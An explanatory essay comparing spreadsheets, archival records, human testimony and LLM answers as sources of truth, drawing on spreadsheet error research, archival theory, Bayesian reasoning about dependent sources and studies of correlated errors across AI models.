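# Spreadsheets, documents and human testimony as sources of truth, and what the comparison implies for trusting AI outputs

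## What it means to treat a record, a person or an AI answer as a source of truth

Most of what people know about money, property and past events comes from files, other people, measuring devices and, since the early 2020s, AI systems that write answers to questions, rather than from their own observation. When these sources disagree, whoever has to act must decide which to believe. Offices and software teams usually call the chosen source the "source of truth".

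Suppose a school holds a summer fair with ten stalls, each of which starts the day with £25 of change from the school safe. A volunteer types each stall's cash count into a spreadsheet, mistakenly including the change as takings, and the total comes to £4,310. A parent returns the £250 of change to the safe and takes the remaining £4,060 to the bank. The spreadsheet's arithmetic is correct, but it now shows a £250 shortfall. The parent rightly says that there was none. The head teacher will probably side with the spreadsheet, because it will show the same £250 tomorrow, while the parent may hesitate over the details of the afternoon. The same kind of conflict ended in prison for some of the people whom the British Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls in its Horizon computer system.

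### Records, testimony and instrument readings

The school's spreadsheet is a record, meaning information fixed in a lasting form, as are letters, minutes and logs. What the parent says is testimony, a person's statement that something is so, offered for others to believe. The two were once closer. Smith (2014), in *Document Acts*, a philosophical account of what people do with documents, cites the historian Michael Clanchy's finding that the meaning of "to record" changed in thirteenth-century England from bearing oral witness to producing a document.

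An instrument reading is the output of a device, such as a thermometer, that people trust because they know its error rate. Philosophers have mostly distinguished readings from testimony. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) quote Elizabeth Fricker's remark that nobody counts thermometers or fuel gauges as testifying, but they argue that automated announcements and voice interfaces fit neither category well.

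People can learn a device's error rate by comparing it with other devices. Freiman and Miller illustrate this with the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early thermometers filled with water and with mercury agreed at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius but gave different temperatures in the same lukewarm bath, and there was no master thermometer to check them against. Scientists worked out likely causes of the discrepancy, adjusted the instruments until they agreed as far as possible, and used the ones they judged best as the standard for the next generation. Trust in modern thermometers rests on that history of comparison.

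Comparison of this kind only helps if the sources are independent, meaning that their errors do not share a cause. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch will agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Accountants use the term reconciliation for comparing a figure with one obtained independently of it. The school did this when it compared the stall counts with the bank deposit. It found a difference of £250 but not which figure was wrong, and a count of the coins in the safe would have settled that.

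### Persistence, accuracy and accountability

The head teacher prefers the spreadsheet for its persistence, meaning that it stays available and unchanged over time, but needs accuracy, which is agreement between what is stated and what is the case. A third property, accountability, means that someone can be identified, questioned and made to answer for a statement. The 2001 edition of the international standard for records management defined accountability as the principle that individuals, organisations and the community are responsible for their actions and may have to explain them to others. The second edition, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), dropped the entry.

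Any of these properties can occur alone, as persistence does in Plimpton 322, a clay tablet that a scribe in southern Mesopotamia covered with rows and columns of numbers around 1800 BC. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026), a study of 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents, begins with this tablet. At least two of the tablet's entries appear to be wrong, including a miscopied digit that has lasted nearly four thousand years, with no one left to ask about it.

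A statement can also be accurate without being recorded or traceable to anyone. Suppose a stranger on a station platform calls out that the 9:40 leaves from platform 6, then walks off. The train does leave from platform 6, but nobody wrote the remark down and nobody could find the stranger again. Someone can also be accountable for a statement that is false and unsupported by any record. Suppose a shop manager tells a food inspector, from memory, that the freezer stayed at minus 18 degrees all week. It did not, and no log exists, but the inspector knows who made the statement and can come back and demand an explanation.

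Consistency means agreement between parts of a record, between copies, or between repeated answers, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the volunteer pastes the incorrect £250 into the treasurer's report and the governors' minutes, three documents agree because they all contain the same error.

### Two senses of "source of truth"

Organisations designate a source of truth because their copies of the same information differ. The sales team, the warehouse and the accounts office each hold an address for the same customer, the addresses come to differ, and somebody decides to treat the one in the accounts system as authoritative. Staff then edit the address only there, and every other system copies it. In this sense, a source of truth is the record an organisation has agreed to treat as authoritative, whether or not its contents are correct.

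DESE Research's *The Digital Engineering Ecosystem*, a defence contractor's glossary, defines authoritative data as data that comes from a credible source, has been validated as authoritative by a data officer, and is listed in a master catalogue. The last two conditions concern what people inside the organisation have done with the data. The Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2026), an information sheet for US defence programmes, describes digital models of a system, with their underlying data, as providing "an authoritative source of truth for stakeholders". In the same document, engineers are expected to verify, validate and accredit those models for their intended use, so designation may well come with serious checking. But a source can be designated authoritative without serious checking, and the label looks the same in both cases.

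In everyday speech, "source of truth" can also mean a statement that matches the facts. Calling that accuracy, and keeping "source of truth" for the designated record, avoids confusion. Suppose the customer has moved, and a warehouse worker who heard this from the driver corrects the address in the warehouse system. Overnight, the software works as designed and copies the old address back from the accounts system, which is the designated record. The two systems agree again, but both have the old address, so the parcel goes to the wrong house.

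Designating a record as the source of truth is useful because a firm can then correct a wrong address in one place. But the designation only establishes which copy to follow, and people readily assume that it also establishes what is true.

### Documents that make something so

For some documents those two questions have the same answer, or very nearly. Smith uses the term "document act" for what people do with documents as documents, such as signing, stamping, registering or annulling them, and he points out that many such acts create something. A statute of incorporation creates a corporation, a stock certificate creates capital, and an IOU creates an obligation to pay. Documents can also end what others began, as a divorce decree ends a marriage. People can also create obligations by promising aloud, but the spoken words don't last. In a small community, people can remember the resulting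 debt. Smith argues that among strangers, and over periods longer than a human memory, documents have to preserve it, and the document then serves as evidence of the right it helped create.

An entry in a share register or land title can determine who owns the shares or land, if the law gives it that effect. A clerk who enters a new name in such a share register changes who owns the shares. A warehouse stock list only describes what is in the building, so if a clerk types "100 chairs" and there are 96, the list is wrong.

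This difference reflects a distinction that Smith and Searle discuss in *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003). Brute facts exist independently of human institutions, while institutional facts depend on them. The existence of the planet Earth is a brute fact, and the existence of Utah is an institutional one. Documents can create institutional facts, but they can't determine where £250 in coins is.

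Even within the institutional realm, the power has limits. Smith lists error, forgery, invalidity and a challenge by an official among the ways a document act can fail. He has also argued against Searle that an institutional fact can fail to obtain even though people represent it as obtaining. Almäng replies in *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* that Searle's position survives this objection for a certain class of legal facts, once one separates three kinds of institutional fact and three kinds of representation that sustain them. They disagree about how far a document can be wrong on its own subject, but none of them holds that a stock list is right about the chairs it records just because it is a list.

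In practice, though, the two kinds of document look alike. Both have rows, names, amounts and dates, and the same office often keeps both, so staff who have learned that they cannot argue with the share register may treat the cash sheet the same way. Smith includes the statement of accounts among the documents that create things, but he says it creates an audit trail. It does not create the money. If the parent had signed an IOU for £250, she would normally owe that amount, but the spreadsheet line "shortfall: £250" creates no debt and, like any other report, needs evidence to support it.

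### The archivists' vocabulary

Archivists have had to think about when to trust a record for longer than most people, because they vouch for documents whose authors are dead. Luciana Duranti's 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity*, often cited in later work on electronic records, distinguishes authenticity from reliability. A record is authentic when it is the document it claims to be. It is reliable when people can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. Reliability depends only on how complete the record's form is (a date and a signature are the most common requirements) and how closely the procedure for making it was controlled. Proving that a record is authentic therefore doesn't make it more reliable. An electronic seal on a carelessly made message shows that the message is unaltered, but doesn't correct any errors in it.

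In one of Duranti's examples, a manager sends an employee two memos. The manager signs the first and sends it through the records office, but e-mails the second directly with no controls. Both are originals, but Duranti holds that the employee may safely act on the first as fact and should verify the second. She also thought the electronic records of her day might be authentic but were "certainly not reliable", because organisations had put their effort into protecting records from tampering and very little into how staff made them.

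Under the 2016 ISO standard, an authentic record is provably what it purports to be and comes from the stated sender at the stated time. A reliable record has contents that people can trust as a full and accurate representation of the facts. The standard recommends that people with direct knowledge, or a system in routine use, make the record at the time of the event or soon afterwards. A document made that close to the events it describes is called contemporaneous, and courts and historians tend to value it for that reason. The standard also requires integrity, which the Digital Preservation Coalition explains as being complete and unaltered, with any authorised additions marked and traceable. Finally, a record must be usable, which means that people can find and read it.

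Accuracy is separate from all of these. The archival definition in InterPARES Trust's *accuracy*, an entry in the terminology database of an international research project on digital records, equates accuracy with the truthfulness of the content and states that only analysis of the content can establish it. Duranti allows that people may presume a record truthful if it is both reliable and authentic, which is a sensible working rule but still a presumption. The school could design a strict form for cash counts, with a date, a signature and a countersignature, and lock the completed forms in a cabinet. If the form has no box for the change that each stall started with, the records will still wrongly show a shortfall at every fair.

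Provenance is the traceable history of where a statement or record came from and how it was changed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* compares it to a notary, a trusted third party who confirms who signed a document, when, and that they did so willingly. This helps establish whether the volunteer really made the sheet on the day of the fair, but a notary who watched her sign it would not have noticed the £25 in each tin.

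### How a spreadsheet and a language model produce their output

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Some hold inputs, which a person types or another system supplies, and others hold formulas, which refer to cells by their position. In the school's file, cells B2 to B11 hold the ten stall counts, B12 holds the formula =SUM(B2:B11), B13 holds the bank deposit and B14 holds =B12-B13. When someone changes an input, the program recalculates every formula that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The same inputs and formulas normally give the same result. The screen shows only the result until someone selects the cell. The program carries out the formula as written and has no information about what its author meant. If someone enters an eleventh stall in a row outside the range B2 to B11, the total omits it without warning, and if someone hides a row inside the range, the total still includes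 it. Researchers measure the quality of spreadsheets by the cell error rate, the share of calculated or entered cells that are wrong. (Thorne and Collins use only calculating cells as the denominator.) Three wrong cells in 200 make a rate of 1.5 percent, though if one of them is B12, it can make every result that depends on it wrong.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts billions of numerical values inside the model so that its predictions fit the training text, and further training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model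 does not store each fact in its own place, as a spreadsheet can in a cell, so a user cannot select a sentence and see the formula behind it. The same question can also bring different answers, because the software often chooses among likely tokens partly at random. Many current systems first search the web or an organisation's files and give the model what they find, which gives readers something to check the answer against. The model still composes the answer, and it can produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations.

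An agent is an LLM set up to carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a file editor, so it can build the school's spreadsheet. The spreadsheet program would still do the addition reliably, but the LLM would have chosen the formula and the range.

An answer in a chat window has little persistence until somebody saves it. Its accountability is doubtful from the start. Duranti (2025) notes in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* that under existing frameworks an AI system does not count as the author responsible for the actions it documents. Saving the answer changes only its persistence. If the head teacher asks an AI system to summarise the fair's finances and files the reply with the governors' papers, the £250 shortfall gains a date, a file name and a place in the official record, even though the coins are still in the safe.

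## Why unchanged and consistent records can still be false

Organisations that rely on records work hard to prevent unnoticed changes, usually with version history, cryptographic hashes, append-only logs and signed provenance labels. Each of these tools proves something about what happened to a record after someone created it.

### What protection against change proves

Version history is a program's record of each edit, when it was made and which account made it. If the school had kept its cash sheet in an online office program, the head teacher could see that the volunteer's account entered the last stall count on the afternoon of the fair and that no account has edited it since. This is evidence of what the program logged, and it depends on the honesty of whoever administers the program. It also identifies only the account, which someone other than the volunteer may have been using.

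A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit string whether the file has one cell or a million. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and the method is secure only as long as nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If the head teacher e-mails the hash to the governors on the evening of the fair, and the file still gives the same hash a year later, it has not changed since that evening. Somebody else has to hold the original hash, because a person who alters the file can easily calculate a new one.

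People can add entries to an append-only log but cannot edit or delete old ones. In many such logs, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. Anyone who has kept a recent hash can then confirm that the entries up to that point are intact and in their original order. A clerk who finds a mistake has to add the correction as a new entry, and the mistake stays in the log. The log also does not prevent people from leaving events out.

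A signed provenance label is a statement attached to a file about who issued it, and sometimes about which camera, editing program or AI system produced it. The issuer signs the label with a secret number called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this label for exactly this content, but the label may still be false, and the signer may have stolen the key.

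These tools can rule out tampering, which is one way for a record to become false. But they do not correct information that was already wrong when someone entered it, such as the volunteer's extra £250.

### Gene names that turned into dates

By default, Excel converts gene symbols such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar. Researchers first described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) screened 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. They used scripts to search columns of gene symbols for dates and similar conversions, then checked every suspect file by hand. They confirmed errors in 987 files from 704 papers, which was 19.6 percent of the papers with gene lists in Excel.

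Keeping such a file unchanged preserves its errors, which sometimes can't be corrected. In 166 of the 987 files, Ziemann and his colleagues found no other information from which a reader could work out the original gene names. Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gene Updater* that "Mar-01" can stand for either MARC1 or MARCH1, two genes with different functions, so a reader who recognises the error still can't tell which gene the scientist typed.

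Publicity did not reduce these errors much. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, examined papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 30.9 percent of the 11,117 that had gene lists in Excel, with no real decline after 2016. Their figure is higher than the earlier one partly because they sampled a wider range of journals and partly because they also counted gene names that had become five-digit numbers. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days, so a gene name that has turned into a date can then turn into a number that no longer looks like a date.

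The committee that names human genes eventually changed the affected symbols. Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022) report 27 new symbols in *The importance of being the HGNC*, the committee's own account. Thorne and Collins date the renaming to 2020. MARCH1 is now MARCHF1, which Excel does not convert to a date, but the renaming did not correct existing files or help scientists who kept using the old symbols. When Koh and colleagues checked files published in June 2022 by a group of major journals, 28 of the 81 files with gene symbols had date errors.

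Microsoft broadly released a setting that turns the conversion off in October 2023, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Conversion remains the default, as Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel* shows. A recent guide for biologists, *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, still calls the corrupted symbols "unfortunately common" in a major public repository of genetic data.

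Original answers can be recovered if a separate record survives. In a Turkish survey of patients' medicine use, *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use*, staff typed a patient's answers as codes separated by full stops, and the software turned eleven cells into dates, changing "1.3.4" to 1 March 2004, for example. The researchers worked out the codes from the dates and confirmed all eleven against the paper questionnaires.

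### The Edinburgh ventilation sheet

The designers of a new children's hospital in Edinburgh used a workbook called the environmental matrix to set out the ventilation for 1,839 rooms and spaces. National guidance recommended ten air changes an hour in critical care. NHS Lothian's *Governance and Internal Controls* (2020), an internal audit for the health board that commissioned the hospital, found the correct figure in an incomplete version of the matrix from 2010. The 2012 version had four air changes in every critical care row, although its guidance sheet still gave ten. Nobody identified the error until June 2019, about seven years later (Thorne and Collins give eight).

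The Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Interim Report* (2025) attributes the wrong figures to a mistake in copying information into the cells. The auditors give more weight to an early decision to treat all 20 four-bed rooms as one generic type, when three of them were in critical care. Either way, bidders could not ask the engineers who made the matrix whether the low values were deliberate, because the health board had kept those engineers out of the procurement.

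For about three years the workbook contradicted itself in a way a careful reader could have noticed. In 2015, somebody added the word "isolation" to the guidance sheet, so that ten air changes seemed to apply only to isolation rooms. The auditors thought it reasonable to assume that the building contractor had made the edit. The contractor was supposed to mark all changes in red, but this one was not, and the health board's team missed it. The edit made the workbook more consistent, but the critical care figures were still wrong.

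Later checks mostly compared the matrix with things that came from it. Reviewers raised about fifty points on it, and in 2016 they noticed that it listed en-suite bathrooms that the critical care rooms did not have, but they passed over the air changes. An independent tester certified the building complete after comparing it with the agreed design data, including the matrix, but that comparison could only show that the builders had followed the design. Years earlier, one bidder had submitted a matrix with the correct figures, which could have exposed the mistake, but nobody followed up the difference. The hospital opened in 2021, two years late, after a £16 million upgrade, according to the BBC's *Sick Kids opening delayed by unclear NHS design*.

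### The 2026 Hobart Cup

Some staff at the Elwick racecourse in Hobart, Tasmania, knew that their spreadsheet was wrong, whereas nobody in Edinburgh seems to have known. The Elwick sheet showed track workers where to place the starting barriers when the inside rail was in different positions. *Investigation into the incorrect placement of starting barriers* (Carroll, 2026), the report of Tasmania's racing integrity commissioner, found that the sheet's figures for 2,400-metre races had been wrong since at least 2021. The experienced staff ignored those figures and put the barriers in the right place, but they never corrected the sheet or told a manager about it.

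Two key members of that staff resigned in late 2025. People gave conflicting accounts of what was said during the extended handover, but Carroll was satisfied that nobody told the new staff about the error. On 8 February 2026 the new staff followed the spreadsheet and marked the start of the Hobart Cup 37.71 metres too far forward.

The barrier attendants noticed the mistake almost at once, because they remembered where the barriers had stood in earlier years. At 4:40 pm, five minutes before the scheduled start, the starter telephoned a former track worker who was there as a spectator and who confirmed the mistake. Two minutes later the starter told the chief steward, who decided to go ahead with the race. The winner's time was listed as a race record until the racing authority withdrew it. People relying on memory had correctly identified the spreadsheet's error, though Carroll considered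 it reasonable for the new staff to have trusted the sheet.

The stewards' written report shows that an error can also survive a revision. The first version gave the wrong date for the race meeting, 8 January, and did not mention the distance. The second version, three days later, added a note about the distance but kept the wrong date. The racing authority did not correct the date until April.

### How much agreement is worth

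The chief steward had heard, through the starter, that several people thought the barriers were wrong. The new staff could have replied that their marks on the track matched the spreadsheet exactly. But that match could not show that the spreadsheet was right, because the marks came from it. Probability theory gives a way to measure how much the complaints and the match each count as evidence.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1:1, and a source that is right 80 percent of the time reports that it is true. The source would report this with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those probabilities, which is 4, so the odds become 4:1. If a second source with the same reliability and independent errors agrees, the odds become 16:1. If the second source copied the first, it would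 agree whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 4:1.

Partial copying falls in between. Let *r* be the reliability of each source and *c* the probability that the second source copies the first instead of finding out for itself. When both say yes:

odds after = odds before × *r* / (1 − *r*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)]

If *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the last fraction is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the second source raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1.

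| Who says that the claim is true | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4:1 | 80% |
| Two independent sources | 16:1 | 94% |
| One source and a copy of it | 4:1 | 80% |
| One source and another that copies it half the time | 6:1 | 86% |

The formula assumes that both sources are equally reliable, that they err equally often in each direction, and that copying is no more likely when the claim is true. It also assumes that the listener can't tell whether one source copied the other. This last assumption is usually realistic in an office, because a figure in the minutes looks the same whether the secretary counted the money or copied the treasurer's report.

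Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and each source is right 80 percent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If two independent sources give the same answer, the odds that it is right are 144:1, because they would rarely make the same mistake. So if two sources do share a mistake, the likely explanation is copying or some other common cause.

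In 1999, an inspector at the Sellafield nuclear plant caught a fraud by noticing that measurements from different lots of fuel pellets were suspiciously similar. Thorne and Collins recount that quality-control workers had copied completed inspection spreadsheets and changed the lot and batch numbers. Each sheet looked normal on its own, but real measurements should vary between lots.

### Coherence and truth

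Witnesses usually do more than repeat one another. One might say that the parent left the school at five, and another that she reached the bank at ten past five. Philosophers use "coherence" to mean how well a set of statements fits together, and many have hoped that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no general ranking of stories by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true. Their proof assumes conditions that favour coherence. Each statement comes from its own source, the sources are independent and equally reliable, and the two stories are equally likely at the outset to be entirely true.

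A more coherent story is not always more likely to be true, as a small example shows. Stories A and B each consist of three statements and have a 10 percent chance of being wholly true. In A there is a 30 percent chance that exactly one statement is false and a 60 percent chance that all three are. In B there is a 90 percent chance that exactly two are false. For each story, three independent sources each vouch for a different statement. If the sources are right 80 percent of the time, A becomes 54 percent likely to be wholly true and B 64 percent. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, A is slightly more likely than B, at 21 percent against 20. Coherence, as Bovens and Hartmann define it, depends on how the statements relate to one another, not on who makes them. Whichever story a measure ranks as more coherent, that story will be the less probable one at some level of source reliability.

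Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005), using a model in which witnesses are either fully reliable or answering at random, and nobody knows which. He also argued that agreement adds no support to a claim unless each source has some credibility of its own and the sources are at least partly independent. The formula above gives the same answer, since sources that are right half the time each contribute a factor of 1, however many agree.

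Despite both results, a claim becomes more probable when independent and fairly reliable sources agree on it, as the table shows. But the proofs rule out judging a story by its fit alone, without knowing how reliable the sources are. Both proofs also assume independence, which real files and witnesses often lack.

### When AI answers agree

People often test an AI answer by asking the question again, which shows how much the answer depends on the random choice of tokens. If nine answers in ten agree, the model is very likely to give that answer. But all ten answers come from the same training, so if that training made the model likely to give a false answer, asking again will usually produce the same false answer.

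Majority voting over repeated answers can still raise accuracy. If a model gets a particular yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time, the majority of five answers will be right 68 percent of the time, and more answers would improve on that. If the model gets the question right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of five will be right just 32 percent of the time. Voting cancels random slips and reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often. It works best where wrong answers scatter, as they often do in arithmetic, because the right answer can then win with well under half the votes. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the study that made the method popular, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had models solve each problem many times and took the most common final answer. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems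 rose by as much as 17.9 percentage points.

Different AI models may not be independent witnesses, because the companies that build them train on much of the same public text and sometimes base one model on another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Related models often did. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

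*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. It measured how closely the errors matched using the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlations for the three pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.82. The average was about the same after the researchers removed questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training, which left 414. For human forecasters, the study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Any group of forecasters will also tend to miss the same surprises.

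If three forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, averaging their forecasts cuts the average squared error by two thirds when their errors are independent. The reduction is 53 percent at a correlation of 0.2, and only 15 percent at the models' average correlation of 0.77.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested voting by having fifteen models answer multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent and three wrong options were equally likely, they would match only a third of the time. The majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting provided no way to identify it.

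Comparing a vote with the best model is a little unfair, since nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. The vote still did much worse than it would have if the models' errors had been independent. If fifteen independent sources were each right 80 percent of the time, the majority would be right on more than 99 percent of yes-or-no questions.

The Colombian study concludes that improvement must come from better models or from grounding their answers in source documents. Source documents add evidence from outside the models, but models that use the same document can also repeat the same error. If two AI systems had worked from the racecourse spreadsheet, both would probably have put the Hobart start in the same wrong place, and someone would still have had to measure the track.

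## How errors enter spreadsheets and survive checking

The spreadsheets in Edinburgh and Hobart held wrong figures for years before anyone corrected them. Researchers have studied such errors since the 1980s, mainly in two ways. Some ask volunteers to build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, which makes every mistake visible. Others inspect spreadsheets that organisations already use, without a list of right answers to check them against.

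### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), the business researcher Raymond Panko sorts the mistakes that produce wrong numbers into three types. A mechanical error is a slip in typing or pointing, such as entering £341 for £431. A logic error is a wrong method, or a correct method written incorrectly as a formula, such as taking 20 percent off a price by dividing it by 1.2. An omission error leaves out something the calculation needs, such as a cake stall that nobody entered.

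*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) describes an experiment in which 45 percent of the mistakes were logic errors, 31 percent were omissions and 23 percent were mechanical errors. In another experiment, people had to price a wall that crews of two would build in three eight-hour days. Over half of the errors were omissions, because people kept forgetting to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. Mistyped numbers, probably what most people think of as spreadsheet errors, were rare.

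These categories work best when a researcher can watch the mistake happen. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, point out that an inspector usually sees only the finished cell. The school fair spreadsheet would look the same whether the volunteer believed that the change in the tins counted as takings (a logic error) or forgot about it (an omission).

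Panko also distinguishes errors from risky practices that have not yet produced a wrong number. The most common is hard-coding, which means typing a number such as a tax rate directly into a formula. The result is right until the rate changes and somebody forgets to update one of the formulas that contain it. Some studies count hard-coding as an error and others do not, so their figures are hard to compare.

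### How often people make errors

Across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, Panko found an average cell error rate of 3.9 percent. That falls within the 1 to 5 percent he gives as the usual range for simple but non-trivial mental work such as writing and calculating, a range Thorne and Collins still use for spreadsheets in 2026. Large collections of software inspections found similar rates, with mistakes in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines of code.

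For spreadsheets in use, Panko combined six sets of intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditing firms. They covered 85 spreadsheets and found errors in 94 percent. Two of the six also reported cell error rates, which were between 1.2 and 2.5 percent. So people get at least 95 cells in 100 right, but nearly all their spreadsheets seem to contain a mistake because each has so many cells.

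### How small error rates add up

Let *e* be the probability that any one cell is wrong and *n* the number of cells that a result depends on. Each cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. If errors are independent, the probability that all *n* cells are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With a 1 percent error rate per cell, 100 cells have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^100). At Panko's average error rate of 3.9 percent, 25 cells are enough to reach 63 percent.

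| Cells the result depends on | 1% of cells wrong | 2% of cells wrong | 3.9% of cells wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 25 | 22% | 40% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

People often underestimate how likely a spreadsheet is to contain an error. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that many people who hear of a 5 percent error rate per formula expect a 15 or 20 percent chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet. At that rate, a spreadsheet with only ten formulas has a 40 percent chance of containing an error.

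The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every error reaches the result. The wall problem, whose model solution has 25 cells, allows a rough test. Undergraduates had a cell error rate of 2.2 percent, so the formula predicts errors in 43 percent of their spreadsheets, but the actual figure was 35 percent. For 17 experienced business students, with a rate of 1.1 percent, the prediction and the result were both 24 percent. The formula tends to predict too many faulty spreadsheets when errors cluster, as when someone who misreads the problem makes several mistakes in one file while other people's files have none.

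Copying makes errors cluster much more. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008, *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*) audited 50 spreadsheets in use and found 483 separate mistakes affecting 4,855 cells, or about ten cells each, because people had copied faulty formulas along rows and down columns. So *n* should be the number of formulas somebody wrote, excluding copies. The median spreadsheet in the audit had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 distinct ones, depending on which program counted them. Even with 105 formulas, a 1 percent error rate gives a 65 percent chance of at least one error.

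The second assumption fails more often. An error may be in a part of the spreadsheet that nobody uses any more, or two errors may cancel out. The formula therefore gives the chance that a spreadsheet contains a mistake, which is higher than the chance that its final figure is wrong.

### What checking finds

Finding an error is harder than avoiding one. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people who inspected spreadsheets found 60 percent of the errors on average. If a file has four errors and an inspector has a 60 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four is 13 percent. If someone inspects the 100-cell spreadsheet in the bottom right of the table above and corrects 60 percent of its errors, the chance that at least one remains falls from 98 percent to 79 percent.

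Detection rates also vary widely around that average, depending on the error. In one study Panko cites, experienced developers searched for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 60 percent caught even the simplest ones, fewer than one in ten caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Panko roughly estimates that inspectors catch 85 to 99 percent of typing and pointing slips and 40 to 60 percent of wrong formulas, but almost none of the mistakes in a spreadsheet's overall design, including omissions. This makes sense for omissions, because an inspector goes through the cells that are there. A missing cake stall has no cell, so the inspector can notice it only by knowing something about the fair.

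Seeing the formulas may not help much either. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 business students searched for eight errors. They found about half, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. In practice, many people only check whether the results seem reasonable. Panko compares this to drinking whiskey for a cold, which is popular but does not cure it. He thinks people should still do this check, since it takes little effort, but should not rely on it alone.

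More inspectors find more errors. In an experiment by Panko, individuals caught 63 percent of errors and teams of three caught 83 percent. If each person had an independent 63 percent chance of catching any given error, three people together would catch 95 percent. The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for everybody to find, so a second and third reader tend to miss what the first one missed.

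Auditing software is no substitute for people checking the spreadsheet. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, the automatic tests in one of the two programs flagged only 36 percent of the faulty cells the auditors eventually identified, and 90 percent of the flags were false alarms. The auditors still found the program useful, mostly because its maps of each sheet helped them spot formulas that broke the pattern of neighbouring cells.

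Software companies deal with the same human error rates by testing heavily. Panko cites a survey of 84 projects in which testing took 27 to 34 percent of development resources. People rarely inspect spreadsheets in detail. In an unpublished study, Panko asked spreadsheet developers whether they spent 20 to 40 percent of their time on testing, and they typically replied that this would be crazy.

### Why people trust their own spreadsheets

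Most spreadsheet builders sincerely think they have few errors to find, so carelessness is not the only reason they test too little. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) reports an experiment in which 35 students working alone built a two-year profit forecast for a company. On average, they estimated an 18 percent chance that they had made an error, but 86 percent of them had made one. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

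Panko's main explanation is a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players judge their own chances well because they learn the outcome of every hand and analyse it. Blackjack dealers see just as many cards but don't need to study the outcomes, and they judge the odds no better than anyone else. People who build spreadsheets are more like the dealers, because a wrong total looks like a right one and they don't learn about their remaining mistakes unless somebody tests the file.

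In a second experiment, students estimated a 49 percent chance of error on average before they built their spreadsheets and 38 percent afterwards. Panko thinks that correcting some errors along the way made them more confident, though they could not know how many they had missed.

In the second experiment, he also gave half of the students a written warning that 80 percent of earlier students had got one of the two tasks wrong and 40 percent had got the other wrong. Seven of the 28 warned students (25 percent) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 others (7 percent). With so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain, and three quarters of the warned students still made an error.

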